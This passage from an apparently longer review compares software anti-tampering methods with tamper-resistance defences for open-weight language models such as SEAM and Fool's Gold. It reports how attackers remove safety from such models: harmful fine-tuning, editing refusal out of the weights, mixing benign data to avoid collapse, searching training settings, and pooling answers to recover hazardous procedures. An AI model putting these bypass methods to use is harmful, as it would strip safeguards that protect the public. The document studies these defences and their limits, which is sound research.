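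SEAM needs only the table's effect along one direction for each gradient. It can estimate that effect by moving the weights a tiny distance ε in that direction, computing the gradient again, and dividing the change in the gradient by ε. For example, the one-weight model from earlier, with a loss of (*w* − 3)², has a gradient of −6 at *w* = 0 and −5.998 at *w* = 0.001. The change of 0.002 divided by 0.001 is 2, the exact second derivative.

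Write *u*ₐ and *u*ᵦ for the two gradients scaled to length 1, and *c* for their cosine. At weights θ, the estimated gradient of the cosine term is

(1/ε) × { [*g*ₐ(θ + ε(*u*ᵦ − *c* *u*ₐ)) − *g*ₐ(θ)] / ‖*g*ₐ‖ + [*g*ᵦ(θ + ε(*u*ₐ − *c* *u*ᵦ)) − *g*ᵦ(θ)] / ‖*g*ᵦ‖ }

In the two-weight example, *u*ᵦ − *c* *u*ₐ = (−0.8, 0.6) + 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6), which is perpendicular to the harmful gradient. The estimate needs only four ordinary gradients per step, two at the current weights and two at shifted weights.

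Wang and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the main part of the error shrinks in proportion to ε. In practice, ε can also be too small, because rounding errors dominate when subtracting two almost identical numbers. They settled on 0.001. Values of 0.000001, or of 0.01 and above, either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the collapse.

### Before and after an attack

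Most of the experiments used Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model. Wang and colleagues trained it with SEAM for 500 steps, using 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 ordinary ones. They measured harmfulness with an automatic classifier that scores the model's answers to harmful requests, and general ability by the average score on four standard tests. Before any attack, the defended model scored 50.8 per cent on those tests and the original 51.6, so the defence barely reduced the model's usefulness to honest users.

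The standard attack used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 training steps, with 20 runs at each of five learning rates. All scores are average percentages.

| Learning rate | Original: harmfulness | Original: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
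| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The original model became harmful at every rate and stayed as capable as before. At a rate of 0.00005, the defended model still refused harmful requests in fluent text, but it was less capable. At 0.0001 it collapsed and produced long strings of words such as "to", "the" and "can". When GPT-4o replaced the classifier as judge, it labelled no more than 2 per cent of the defended model's answers harmful at any rate.

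Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 per cent and its ability exceeds 30 per cent. No attack in their main series met this criterion, including those that used 10,000 harmful examples, a different training algorithm, or LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights.

An attacker did no better by taking very small steps. Training for 2,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005 gave 9.7 per cent harmfulness and 40.5 per cent ability. Training for five times as many steps at a fifth of that rate gave almost the same result, with 9.9 per cent harmfulness and 39.2 per cent ability. Training longer at either rate destroyed the model. The damage seems to depend on how far the attacker moves the weights in total.

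Fine-tuning for harmless purposes worked about as well on the defended model as on the original. The two models reached almost the same accuracy after training to classify film reviews and news articles. The defended model scored 17.3 per cent on school mathematics, against the original's 18.8, and its scores were within 1.5 points of the original's in tests of mathematics and logic, medicine, and law and politics. After training on sensitive but harmless questions, it wrongly refused 8 per cent of safe requests, compared with 14 per cent for the original.

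### Mixed data, unfamiliar harms and other models

When Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary ones, with one in five harmful, the defence kept the model fairly harmless but did not make it self-destruct. The original model's harmfulness rose to 76.6 per cent and the defended model's to only 9.5 per cent, but the defended model's ability stayed at 50.8 per cent, almost exactly where it began. Wang and colleagues describe a gradual loss of ability as the harmful share increases, but these figures hardly show it.

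A developer also can't collect examples of every possible harm, so Wang and colleagues trained the defence on seven categories of harmful request and attacked it with the other seven. At the four higher learning rates, harmfulness stayed at 1.5 per cent or below. At the lowest rate, it reached 11.7 per cent while ability remained at 49.7 per cent. That result meets their own criterion for a compromised model, although they conclude that SEAM remains effective against unseen harms. The defence still reduced harmfulness, which reached 27.1 per cent when the same attack was used on the original model.

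Two attacks also compromised newer models. A Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights reached 17.5 per cent harmfulness with 40.4 per cent ability at a learning rate of 0.0001. One with 8 billion reached 12.6 per cent harmfulness with 35.5 per cent ability at 0.00005. Even before any attack, the defence reduced ability more in the larger model, from 61.5 to 55.2 per cent. Oddly, the smaller model was compromised at a fairly high learning rate but not at lower ones, so an attacker who tries several rates may find one at which the model neither resists nor collapses.

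The 10 per cent threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a slightly stricter one would turn several successes, which lie between 9 and 10 per cent, into failures. But undefended models usually ended up between 65 and 80 per cent in the same tests, and someone who wants a model that reliably answers harmful requests would not be satisfied with 12 per cent.

### Attackers who know how the defence works

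An attacker who knows about gradient coupling can train on ordinary examples alongside the harmful ones to protect the model's abilities. Unless the cosine between the two gradients is exactly −1, some direction lowers both losses. In the two-weight example, a step against the sum of the two gradients lowers each loss by 0.02. The attacker makes only a fifth as much harmful progress as before, but does no damage to the model's abilities.

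Wang and colleagues tried this by adding a benign term to the attacker's loss. With the largest weight they gave it, the defended model reached 9.4 per cent harmfulness and 44.6 per cent ability, while the original reached 65.7 per cent harmfulness. They also tried several other attacks designed with SEAM in mind:

| What the attacker does | Result against SEAM |
|---|---|
| Adds random noise to the harmful gradients | Little change from the attack without noise |
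| Tries to reverse the coupling while training for harm | At most 8.2% harmfulness, with collapse at higher learning rates |
| Leaves the middle layers of the model unchanged | At most 6.7% harmfulness, with less damage to ability at most rates |
| Edits refusal out of the weights directly, without fine-tuning | Succeeds 98% of the time, against 99% for the original model |

The last attack defeats SEAM almost completely. It exploits an earlier finding that refusal in language models depends largely on a single direction in their internal activity. The attacker takes no training steps, so he never follows the harmful gradient and the coupling has no effect. Wang and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate to 36 per cent by also training the model on 500 more varied refusals, a useful repair but a separate defence from the coupling.

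An attempt to repair a collapsed model with 10,000 new examples and 50 times the computing power of the original attack raised its ability only from 24.5 to 25.8 per cent. The collapse is hard to undo by training, though an attacker who kept the original download would not need to undo it.

To explain the collapse, Wang and colleagues plot the gradients from 100 harmful and 100 benign batches of data. The two groups mix together in the original model but point in opposing directions in the defended one. The plots omit the direction in which the gradients vary most, because the groups already differed along it in every model. An angle of more than 90 degrees in the plot therefore doesn't prove that the full gradients are opposed. The tests with and without the cosine term are stronger evidence.

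Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SEAM needs a benign dataset, and that a better one might make the collapse more severe. A set of mathematics problems worked about as well as general instructions, so the choice may not matter much. The team calls for tests against attackers who pursue one specific harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities. Such attackers worry defenders more than those who want a generally disobedient model, because they can accept considerable damage elsewhere. The team also lacked the computing power to test SEAM on very large models.

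### Other ways to make a model collapse

Wang and colleagues describe three related designs. CTRAP, by Yi and colleagues (2025), simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to produce a fixed token after that step. Like TAR, it rehearses the attack, but it trains for a particular kind of collapse. SEAM instead makes two gradients oppose each other, without specifying what form the damage takes. SDD, by Chen and colleagues (2025), is designed so that harmful fine-tuning makes good answers less likely.

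Token Buncher, by Feng and colleagues (2026), deals with harmful reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the attacker rewards the ones he likes. He doesn't have to supply any harmful answers himself, whereas the attacker in SEAM's fine-tuning tests always did.

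## Does a self-destructing model contain a check that can be deceived?

The memory-split attack works because a guard detects changes by reading the program, so the attacker can give it false information. Wang and colleagues' SEAM model collapsed when they fine-tuned it for harm, but no part of the model had checked whether its weights had changed. The absence of such a check is the main reason to think self-destructing models might survive where self-checking code did not.

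### What detects the change, and what then fails

The designs differ in what detects a change, when it does so, and what then causes the failure. Oblivious hashing, which Chen, Venkatesan and colleagues (2002) introduced, falls between guards and self-destructing models. It checks the values a program computes instead of the program's code.

| Design | What detects the change | When | What causes the failure |
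|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking code | A guard that reads the code as data | Whenever the guard runs | Code that responds to a wrong checksum or calculates with it |
| Oblivious hashing | Added instructions that hash computed values | While the program runs | Code that responds to a wrong hash |
| Tamper-responsive hardware | Sensors around the secret | When the intruder disturbs one | A circuit that erases the secret |
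| SEAM | Nothing | There is no moment of detection | The attacker's own training steps |

A guard, a hash or a sensor can detect tampering, but something else has to make the system fail in response. An attacker can therefore keep the detector from registering the change or disable the response. In SEAM, the same step that makes the model more harmful also damages it.

SDD, another self-destructing design, has no detector either. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), SDD's developer trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text. An attacker who wants direct answers has to undo that training, and undoing it is meant to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

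### Nothing to deceive and nothing to cut out

An attacker gains nothing by repeating the memory split on a self-destructing model. He would have to keep the original weights separate from the altered ones and supply the originals to whatever was checking. But the only program that reads the weights during the attack is his own training program, which he already controls. That program needs the current weights, because a gradient computed from the originals would soon point the wrong way.

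The attacker also can't cut the trap out as he would a guard. A guard occupies particular bytes, and Qiu and colleagues could find it by following the data it read. SEAM's gradient coupling is a relation between two slopes, and it involves weights that the model also needs for ordinary work. The weights contain no instructions, so the attacker has no branch to replace, and a developer could not put an ordinary guard in them. Any checksum of the weights would have to be in the program that loads them, and the attacker can use a different program.

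This argument holds for the coupling, which contains no check to deceive. But SEAM also depends on trained refusals, a safeguard that Wang and colleagues edited out of the weights without triggering the collapse.

The lack of a check also gives the attacker some control over whether the model collapses. A guard runs whether or not its designer anticipated the cracker's change, but SEAM's collapse depends on the direction in which the attacker moves the weights, and he chooses that direction. If he adds ordinary examples to his training data, for instance, he may find a step that makes the model more harmful without making it less capable, and he doesn't have to hide that step from a check.

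### Hashing what a program computes

Oblivious hashing was published three years before the memory-split attack and avoids that attack's main trick, but it is still a check. Sinha, Jakubowski and colleagues (2008), the same six researchers, describe the method in a patent, *Integrity ordainment and ascertainment of computer-executable instructions*. The developer scatters hidden instructions through a routine. Each records the current contents of chosen memory locations and the processor's registers, which hold the numbers it is working on. The developer runs the routine on chosen inputs and hashes the record to get the expected value. To check the code later, someone runs the routine on the same inputs and compares the new hash with the expected one. The patent describes this as verifying code "without reading code bytes".

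For example, a routine might add 3 to its input and double the result. Given 4, it computes 7 and then 14. The hash can use the rule from the earlier checksum example (add each value to the total, multiply by 3, and keep the remainder after division by 17). The total is 4 after the first value and 3 after the second, so the expected hash is 3. If a cracker changes the routine to add 5, it computes 9 and 18, and the hash is 16.

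The memory split does not help the attacker here. It makes D(*x*) differ from I(*x*), so a guard would read the original instruction, "add 3". But the processor still executes "add 5", and the hash uses the resulting 9 and 18, so the clean copy, which never runs, has no effect on it. Ahmadvand, Fischer and Banescu (2019), in *SIP Shaker*, therefore conclude that the memory split can deceive checksums but not oblivious hashing.

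This protection works only where the program computes the same values every time. Values that depend on user input, the date or the processor's temperature vary from run to run, and so do their hashes. *Strengthened, Composable, and Quantifiable Software Integrity Protection* (Ahmadvand, 2021) cites an earlier study in which only 13 per cent of instructions were free of such influences. In the paper's own collection of 29 programs, the median was 0.5 per cent. Other researchers had designed a hash in which the varying values cancelled out, but an attacker could then change those values without changing the hash.

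Ahmadvand's remedy is to keep a separate hash for each path through the program. He illustrates it with an electricity meter that charges double at peak hours. Whether an hour will be a peak one isn't known in advance, but on the path for peak hours the test "is this a peak hour?" must have come out true and the multiplier must be 2, so the program can hash both facts. This raises the share of the example's instructions that the hashes cover from 13 to 66 per cent. The hashes still don't cover the line that multiplies consumption by the rate, which someone stealing electricity would want to change.

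A licence check would have the same gap. The program normally takes the path for registered users only when the typed number matches the correct one, so forcing it onto that path with a wrong number would change the hash. But if a cracker altered the earlier instructions so that the comparison always succeeded, the hash would be correct. Ahmadvand protects input-dependent instructions with ordinary checksums and protects those checksums with oblivious hashing. This covers more of the program, but the checksums still read code as data, so the memory split presumably still works on them. *Practical Integrity Protection with Oblivious Hashing*, the conference paper on this combined method, reports a 66 per cent overhead on programs that don't use the processor heavily.

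An attacker can also find and delete an oblivious hash, as Jacob, Jakubowski and Venkatesan acknowledge in *Towards integral binary execution* (2007), where they recommend the technique against the memory-split attack. Their solution, which comes closer to a self-destructing model, is to overlap parts of the program so that they share bytes. A change to one part then also damages another. The overlap is possible on processors whose instructions vary in length, because the same bytes can form different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading.

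This damage, like the damage from gradient coupling, needs no detector. An attacker who understood the overlap could presumably copy the two parts to separate places and alter only one, much as someone attacking SEAM looks for a direction in which the two losses don't conflict. Still, the design suggests that ordinary software can also, to some extent, be made to fail when tampered with, without running a check.

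### Protection fitted to one place

Wurster and colleagues point out that a checksum can't cover parts of a program that change during normal use. But within the part it does cover, it doesn't matter which bit the cracker alters or how many changes he has already made. The guard computes a new checksum every time it runs.

The developer of a self-destructing model has no such second check. SEAM's training makes the harmful and benign gradients oppose each other around the released weights, but nothing measures those gradients after release. The attacker starts from weights that the developer prepared, but after a thousand steps may have reached weights that no one has examined.

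A toy model with one weight *w* shows how the protection could stop working. Suppose the developer releases the model at *w* = 0, the harmful loss is (*w* − 2)², and the benign loss is 1 + *w*(2 − *w*).

| Weight | Harmful loss | Benign loss | Effect of a small harmful step on benign loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as released | 4 | 1 | Raises it |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.75 | Raises it |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Almost none |
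| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 | Lowers it |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | None, since the attack is complete |

At the released weight the two gradients point in opposite directions, so SEAM's cosine would be −1, its ideal value. An attacker who continues past *w* = 1 still ends up with a fully harmful model that is as capable as the one he downloaded. The developer's measurements at *w* = 0 would not have shown this. Real models have billions of weights and may not have a ridge like this one, but a good cosine at the released weights does not rule one out.

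Zloczower and colleagues make this objection to the whole field. They survey fifteen defences and argue that each protects against only a limited range of attacks. Some train the model to withstand small changes to its weights or internal activity, while others scramble the internal features that harmful text activates at the time of training. MLAC, TAR and CTRAP simulate a short attack during training, and SEAM and SDD link progress in harmful training to damage to the model's general abilities. In every case, they write, "nothing enforces that protection once the weights are released". The developer must choose a defence first, and the attacker can then decide how long to train.

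They tested six of the fifteen defenses, including CTRAP and SDD, on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The attack trained a small set of added weights for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. They ran it at three learning rates, for a total of 72 attacks on defended models. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which gives a score from 0 to 1. All 72 attacks left the model more harmful than it was at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

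This is strong evidence that resistance to a short attack doesn't guarantee resistance to a longer one, especially since the attack wasn't designed to beat any particular defence. But "more harmful than at release" is a low bar, and one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low on one of the models throughout. The result is also weaker evidence against self-destructing designs than against the others, because a self-destructing design can succeed even if harmfulness rises, as long as the model becomes useless. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge this, and in some of their attacks harmfulness rose only as general ability fell.

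They did not test SEAM. When Wang and colleagues trained their model for longer on harmful examples alone, this destroyed it, the opposite of what happens in the toy model. So the objection is about something SEAM's training doesn't guarantee, but the experiments don't show that SEAM fails for this reason. An attacker who preserves the model's abilities during training seems more likely to get beyond the prepared region with a useful model, because he can move far from the released weights without triggering the collapse.

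### Which changes set it off

A checksum detects changes regardless of what they do. An owner who fixes a bug or translates a menu triggers the same failure as a cracker who removes the licence check. Vendors can accept this because they don't want customers to alter the program. Developers release open-weight models partly to let people alter them, so a defence that ruined the model after any change would defeat much of the purpose of releasing it.

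A self-destructing model has to respond differently to harmful and benign training, and the developer can define the difference only by example. Later training should damage the model if its gradients resemble those of the developer's harmful examples, and leave it intact if they resemble those of the benign ones. But the model may still collapse under benign training or survive harmful training.

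SEAM did well on one difficult test of the first kind. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. Its general ability score rose from 50.8 to 52.4 per cent, and it still refused 98 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 90 per cent for the original model after the same training. Alarming words alone evidently don't trigger the collapse. TAR poses a greater risk to honest users whose data includes the blocked subject.

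SEAM had more trouble with harmful training that did not trigger the collapse. This happened when most of the data was ordinary or when the harm belonged to a category the developer had left out. A guard has no equivalent weakness, because it needs no examples of what a cracker might do.

Training data can look harmless and still have a harmful effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two ordinary models complied with more harmful requests after training on school mathematics, film reviews or computer code. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found a substantial increase in harmful compliance after training on a general set of instructions, with StrongREJECT scores reaching 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B and a little over 0.20 for two Qwen models. There is no obvious reason why a defence that sorts training by its resemblance to harmful examples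 would react to such data.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned SEAM on ordinary instructions alone, and its harmfulness rose only from 3.8 to 4.0 per cent. But the undefended model stayed at 5.0 per cent after the same training, so the test involved no loss of safety for SEAM to prevent.

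## Does failure after tampering cost the attacker anything?

An attacker whose altered program or model fails can usually try again. How much the failure sets him back depends on what he loses and what he learns from it.

If a program crashes as soon as a check fails, the attacker learns roughly where the check is. Tan, Chen and Jakubowski (2006), in *Delayed and Controlled Failures in Tamper-Resistant Software*, give the example of a program that divides by zero when it detects tampering. A debugger stops at the division, and the check is right beside it, so the attacker can remove both. He may not have to run the program, because deliberate division by zero is so unusual that he can search the file for it. Tan and colleagues observe that researchers had worked mostly on hiding the checks and had neglected the response, where many successful attacks on commercial products began.

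### Planting a failure that comes later

They propose spreading the process over three places in the program. At the first, a check detects the change and leaves a disguised signal in the program's data. At the second, code that reads the signal damages something the program will need later. At the third, the program tries to use the damaged item and fails. (Their prototype combines the first two places for simplicity.)

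Ordinary bugs sometimes behave this way. Tan and colleagues mention an early system called HUW that ran normally for about an hour and then crashed. A faulty module had damaged a shared area of memory, and the program did not use the damaged part until then.

A deliberate failure has to be predictable. If a variable normally lies between 3 and 10, setting it to 100 might crash the program or might do nothing. Tan and colleagues therefore damage pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. The program can run normally until it follows a damaged pointer to an invalid address, and then it crashes. They choose global pointers, which code anywhere in the program can use, because the program usually uses a local pointer too soon after it is damaged. If there are too few global pointers, their tool adds more and makes the program reach some of its ordinary variables through them. This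 slows the program somewhat but lets the developer decide where crashes can happen.

The tool then looks for a function (a named section of the program) in which to plant the damage. It starts with every function and rules out three groups:

- Functions that use the pointer themselves.
- Functions that call those functions, directly or through others. When a program crashes, a debugger lists the functions that are still waiting for a call to finish, and the one that did the damage must not be on that list.
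- Functions that usually run too soon before the pointer's next use.

Tan and colleagues knew of no way to identify the third group from the code alone, so they recorded a typical run of the program and measured the average interval between each pair of functions.

They tested the idea on Winboard, a chess program with 27,000 lines of code and 297 global variables. They planted the damage in each of 800 functions and measured how long the program kept running, which varied by several orders of magnitude. At good sites, the program ran for seconds and made around 10,000 function calls before it crashed. Although the delay is short, that many calls make it hard for the cracker to trace the crash back to the damage.

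The developer can lengthen the delay, for example by planting the damage in a function that runs only about once an hour, or by shifting the pointer by a random amount so that the program crashes only after several shifts. Tan and colleagues imagine a delay of a day, in which case the cracker would have to wait that long to learn that an attempt had failed.

The experiment measured delays, but nobody tried to crack the protected program. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a cracker could watch the pointers while the program runs and look for the instruction that makes one invalid. They recommend disguising the code further and planting several such failures. Delay would also help little against Qiu and colleagues' analysis software, which follows data forward from the check and so doesn't need to start from the crash.

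A program can also get gradually worse instead of crashing. Tan and colleagues suggest distorted graphics, damaged files and loops that take longer each time. They also mention a game in which the player's aim becomes more and more erratic.

The response to tampering can also be probabilistic. Suppose an altered program fails in one run out of ten. A cracker who tests it five times has a 59 per cent chance of seeing no failure, while someone who uses it 50 times has a 99.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The cracker may therefore release a version that worked in his tests but fails for nearly everyone who uses it regularly.

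### The traps in Spyro: Year of the Dragon

A commercial game had already used several of these ideas. Dodd (2001), a programmer at Insomniac Games, writes in *Keeping the Pirates at Bay* that crackers broke the studio's 1999 PlayStation game Spyro 2 in little more than a week, despite its good copy protection. For the sequel, Spyro: Year of the Dragon, he added what he calls crack protection. Guinness World Records lists the sequel as the *First videogame with crack protection* and dates it to 9 October 2000.

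The copy protection checked that the player had an original disc. This check needed the disc drive for about ten seconds, so the game ran it only at startup. Dodd's new checks computed checksums of code in memory, so he could scatter them throughout the game. Several checksums covered the same data, each starting at a different point and moving through it with a different step size. When a check in one part of the game found a change, it altered shared data so that later checksums failed too. This made it hard for a cracker to work out which check had reacted first.

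Dodd assumed that crackers play a game only until the protection they know about stops them, then remove it and release the result. He therefore built four layers of protection, including the disc check, that took effect at different points. Most of the later effects happened out of the player's sight. The protection removed some of the eggs and gems that players collect to open new parts of the game, taking them from levels other than the current one. Occasionally the game crashed in odd ways, and the European version changed languages at random.

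Crackers released several patches that didn't work. A working one took over two months, and the patch for the European version took a month longer. People wasted discs because they could not tell whether the crack was faulty, they had applied it wrongly, or the disc had failed to burn. Some who had played only briefly insisted that a faulty crack worked. Dodd says that most games make 30 to 50 per cent of their sales in the first two months, so the delay covered the period when preventing piracy was worth most. The protection took one programmer three to four weeks, after some months of occasional thought, and used slightly less than 2 per cent of the game's programming time.

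The comparison with Spyro 2 doesn't show how much of the extra time came from delaying the failures, because Dodd also disguised the code on the disc and made the game behave differently under a debugger. He is also assessing his own work. The faulty cracks are better evidence, because the crackers presumably thought they had finished. Dodd also believes they play-tested the game for quite some time before releasing the final crack, which would have taken them more time even after they knew about the hidden failures.

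Dodd wasn't sure how they finally succeeded. He thinks they got past the disc check at startup and then restored the game's original code, so that every later checksum was correct. Delaying the response to a failed check doesn't help against this attack, because no later check fails. The attack resembles the memory-split attack, except that the altered and original code occupy the same memory at different times.

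Delay also hurts the developer, since a cracked game remains playable until the protection acts. Dodd concluded that he had been a little too cautious and had let people with incomplete cracks play too much of the game. But if the failures had come sooner, the crackers might also have noticed them sooner.

### When a genuine copy fails

A checksum doesn't show whether a change was deliberate or accidental. If a scratched disc or faulty memory changed a few bits of protected code, an honest owner might find gems missing or the game in another language. He would have no reason to suspect the disc, and the developer's support staff would have trouble telling his problem from an ordinary bug or a badly cracked copy. The better a developer hides the connection between the check and the failure, the harder the failure is for anyone to diagnose.

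Dodd doesn't describe a false alarm in any genuine copy, but false alarms were his biggest worry. The effects were almost indistinguishable from bugs, so he gave the testers a list that customers don't have. It covered every place that could trigger the protection, how long to wait there, and what to look for. He also kept a switch for building the game without the protection, in case he couldn't make it reliable. An ordinary debugger set off the traps in a protected version, so in practice only Dodd could debug it.

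The consequences are worse if the program damages files, which is one of the responses Tan and colleagues suggest. They also point out that tampered software can look legitimate to untrained consumers. Someone who bought such a copy in good faith, with no intention of pirating it, could therefore lose work.

### Failed attempts and spare copies

A SEAM model that collapses under harmful fine-tuning fails more like the program that divides by zero. The attacker sees the damage as soon as he tries the model, so he knows that those training settings don't work.

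The attacker can delete a collapsed model and start again from his original download with different settings, so it hardly matters to him that Wang and colleagues found such a model very hard to repair.

The attacker may not have to start over. Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints, or copies of the model, during each of their attacks. In one attack on Qwen3-8B with the defence VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 by the end, while the general ability score fell from 0.455 to 0.255 over the whole attack. An attacker who had saved a copy when harmfulness peaked could keep it, although it might already have lost some ability.

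An illustration with invented figures shows how much spare copies matter. Suppose that each trial costs $10 and that one setting in 50 works. An attacker who chooses settings at random needs 50 trials on average, including the successful one, so he should expect to spend $500. If each failure also destroyed something of value, the general formula would be

expected cost = cost of a trial ÷ chance of success + (1 ÷ chance of success − 1) × loss per failure

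| What a failed trial involves | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker makes another copy of the model | 50 × $10 | $500 |
| The attacker loses a $5,000 device | 50 × $10 + 49 × $5,000 | $245,500 |
| The attacker makes another copy, but must spend $200 to find out whether any trial worked | 50 × $210 | $10,500 |

If a model defence made success ten times rarer, at one in 500, the first figure would rise to $5,000, the price of a single device. The comparison understates the advantage of tamper-responsive hardware, because a device that holds the only copy of a secret allows no second trial. Someone attacking a model can also run many trials at once on separate copies, so even if each trial took a day to produce a result, he could have all 50 results the next day.

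The last row of the table suggests that the developer may be able to make it hard for the attacker to tell whether tampering has succeeded, even though the developer can't take away the attacker's spare copies.

### Wrong answers instead of a collapse

The slow damage in Spyro would be difficult to reproduce in a model, because using a model doesn't change its weights and so damage can't build up from one session to the next. But a developer can train a model to fail in a way that looks like success. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) does this for attackers who edit refusal out of the weights without fine-tuning, as in the attack that defeated SEAM almost completely. He assumes the edit succeeds. The edited model then answers hazardous requests fluently and confidently, but often gets something essential wrong, such as a quantity or the order of the steps.

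The program simulates the edit during training and teaches the model to give false answers in that state. Other parts of the loss keep the unedited model's refusals and ordinary answers as they were. Russinovich tested the principle by training Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase. After training with the simulated edit, the model produced the phrase in 0.55 per cent of its answers before a real edit and 99.98 per cent afterwards. With the same training but no simulation, it produced the phrase in 78.31 per cent of answers before the edit and 0.14 per cent afterwards. This is strong evidence that training can tie a behaviour to a particular change in the weights, even though nothing in the model checks for that change.

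Russinovich then trained eight models to give false answers, and seven met his criteria for success. After the edit, between 51 and 90 per cent of their answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, meaning the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same kind of attack. GPT-4.1 made most of these judgements from the text of each answer, so the figures are estimates of how often the procedures would fail.

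The attacker's usual tests hardly detect the fatal flaws that the defence causes in the model's answers. On StrongREJECT prompts about illegal goods and services, the edited Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it. But among the answers that scored at least 0.5, 98 per cent had a fatal flaw with the defence, compared with 38 per cent without it. In another test, Russinovich used reinforcement learning to reward the defended model for complying. The most intensive version scored higher on its own measure than the undefended model used for comparison, but more than half of its answers were fatally flawed.

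An attacker who doubts the answers can ask for many and combine them, expecting correct details to recur and false ones to vary. With 64 answers to each of 24 requests, this produced a fully usable procedure for 2 requests on Qwen3-14B, 6 on gemma-4-31B and 15 on Qwen3.5-27B. The defence is therefore weak on Qwen3.5-27B, although about half of that model's single answers were flawed. In a larger test with 74 requests on Qwen3-14B, combining answers seemed to produce a complete procedure 15 times, but 10 of those contained a false detail.

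Outside information helps the attacker more than further training does. Fine-tuning the edited Qwen3-14B on correct but harmless material reduced fatally flawed answers from 83 to 42 per cent, but the answers still gave only about 16 per cent of the required details correctly, because many of the errors had become vague statements. When Russinovich used answers from an unrelated model instead, 30 per cent of answers were fatally flawed and 38 per cent of the required details were correct.

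The defence also fails if an undefended copy of the same model is public, since an attacker can use that one instead. Russinovich therefore proposes it only for a model's first release. In that case, the attacker's spare copy of the defended model is less useful than it was against SEAM, because he can return to it as often as he likes but will see no reason to in his test scores.

A careful attacker might still discover that something is wrong. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains a second model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts. The second model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts that trigger it. The method works without knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It is designed to find prompts that trigger a behaviour, while the trigger in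 Russinovich's models is a change to the weights. But it might reveal unusual answers in a model that someone has already edited.

An attacker who found the unusual answers would still lack the correct ones. Russinovich also trained a classifier on thousands of labeled answers to pick out flawed ones from their wording. It scored 0.557 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Tests of the model's internal activity could partly filter out flawed answers, but they also discarded many good ones.

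### Who else gets the wrong answers

The hidden failure does some harm even to people who use the model as released. On average, the defended models answered questions about laboratory protocols almost as well as the originals. But the defended gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong values about 5 percentage points more often than the original, and nothing in those answers would show a biologist that the values were wrong.

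People who use edited copies face a greater risk. Russinovich notes that edited versions of almost every popular model appear within days of its release, and that innocent users of them may get false answers stated with confidence. The defence also causes false answers on subjects other than the chemical and biological ones used in training. On 200 prompts about other kinds of harm, 41 per cent of the edited Qwen3-14B's answers were fatally flawed with the defence and 8 per cent without it.

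A wrong procedure can still be dangerous. Russinovich's audit found a potential increase in hazard in 6.9 per cent of the defended models' outputs, compared with 1.3 per cent of the undefended models' naturally flawed outputs. He says nobody has yet shown how to make the false answers consistently safe, and he would require anyone using the defence to disclose it and keep clear records of the model's origin. Disclosure would warn attackers too, but they would still have to work out which answers were wrong.

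## What each defence assumes the attacker will do

Russinovich's defence works only if no undefended copy of the model is public. The other defences also depend on conditions that an attacker may violate, though some are much harder to violate than others.

| Defence | What it assumes | How the attacker breaks the assumption | What that costs him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking code | A program that reads its own code sees what the processor executes | He runs it under a modified operating system | Writing the modification once |
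| Self-checking code that rewrites itself | An emulator is too slow to be useful | He puts up with the emulator, perhaps for a single run | A slowdown of about 1,800 times |
| Self-destructing and similar models | He trains by ordinary gradient descent | He uses a training method that also takes account of the loss landscape's curvature | Perhaps very little, if the method is already public |
| The same models | He trains at roughly the settings the developer expected | He tries other settings | One training run for each attempt |
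| The same models | His data resemble the developer's | He trains on something else | Finding or writing the data |
| The same models | He must train the model to make it harmful | He gets harmful answers without training | Possibly less than a training run |

Designers of self-checking code took the first assumption for granted, but developers of model defences often state their assumptions. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that TAR is the first method to withstand the red-teaming "that we consider", meaning the attacks they tested it against. Someone who publishes a model also needs to know whether real attackers will stay within those limits, and how well the defence works if they don't.

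### Trying other training settings

Fine-tuning a model requires choosing hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, the number of steps and the number of examples in each step. A developer can test a defence against only some combinations of these settings, and an attacker can try others until one works.

Suppose one combination in 20 defeats a defence. A developer who tests five at random has a 77 per cent chance of finding no successful attack, and could honestly report that the defence held. An attacker who tries 40 at random has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one.

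Self-destructing models are especially vulnerable to this kind of search. Wang and colleagues describe a dilemma for the attacker, in which a weak attack fails to restore harmful abilities and a strong one destroys the model. However, two of their own attacks on newer Llama models fell between these outcomes.

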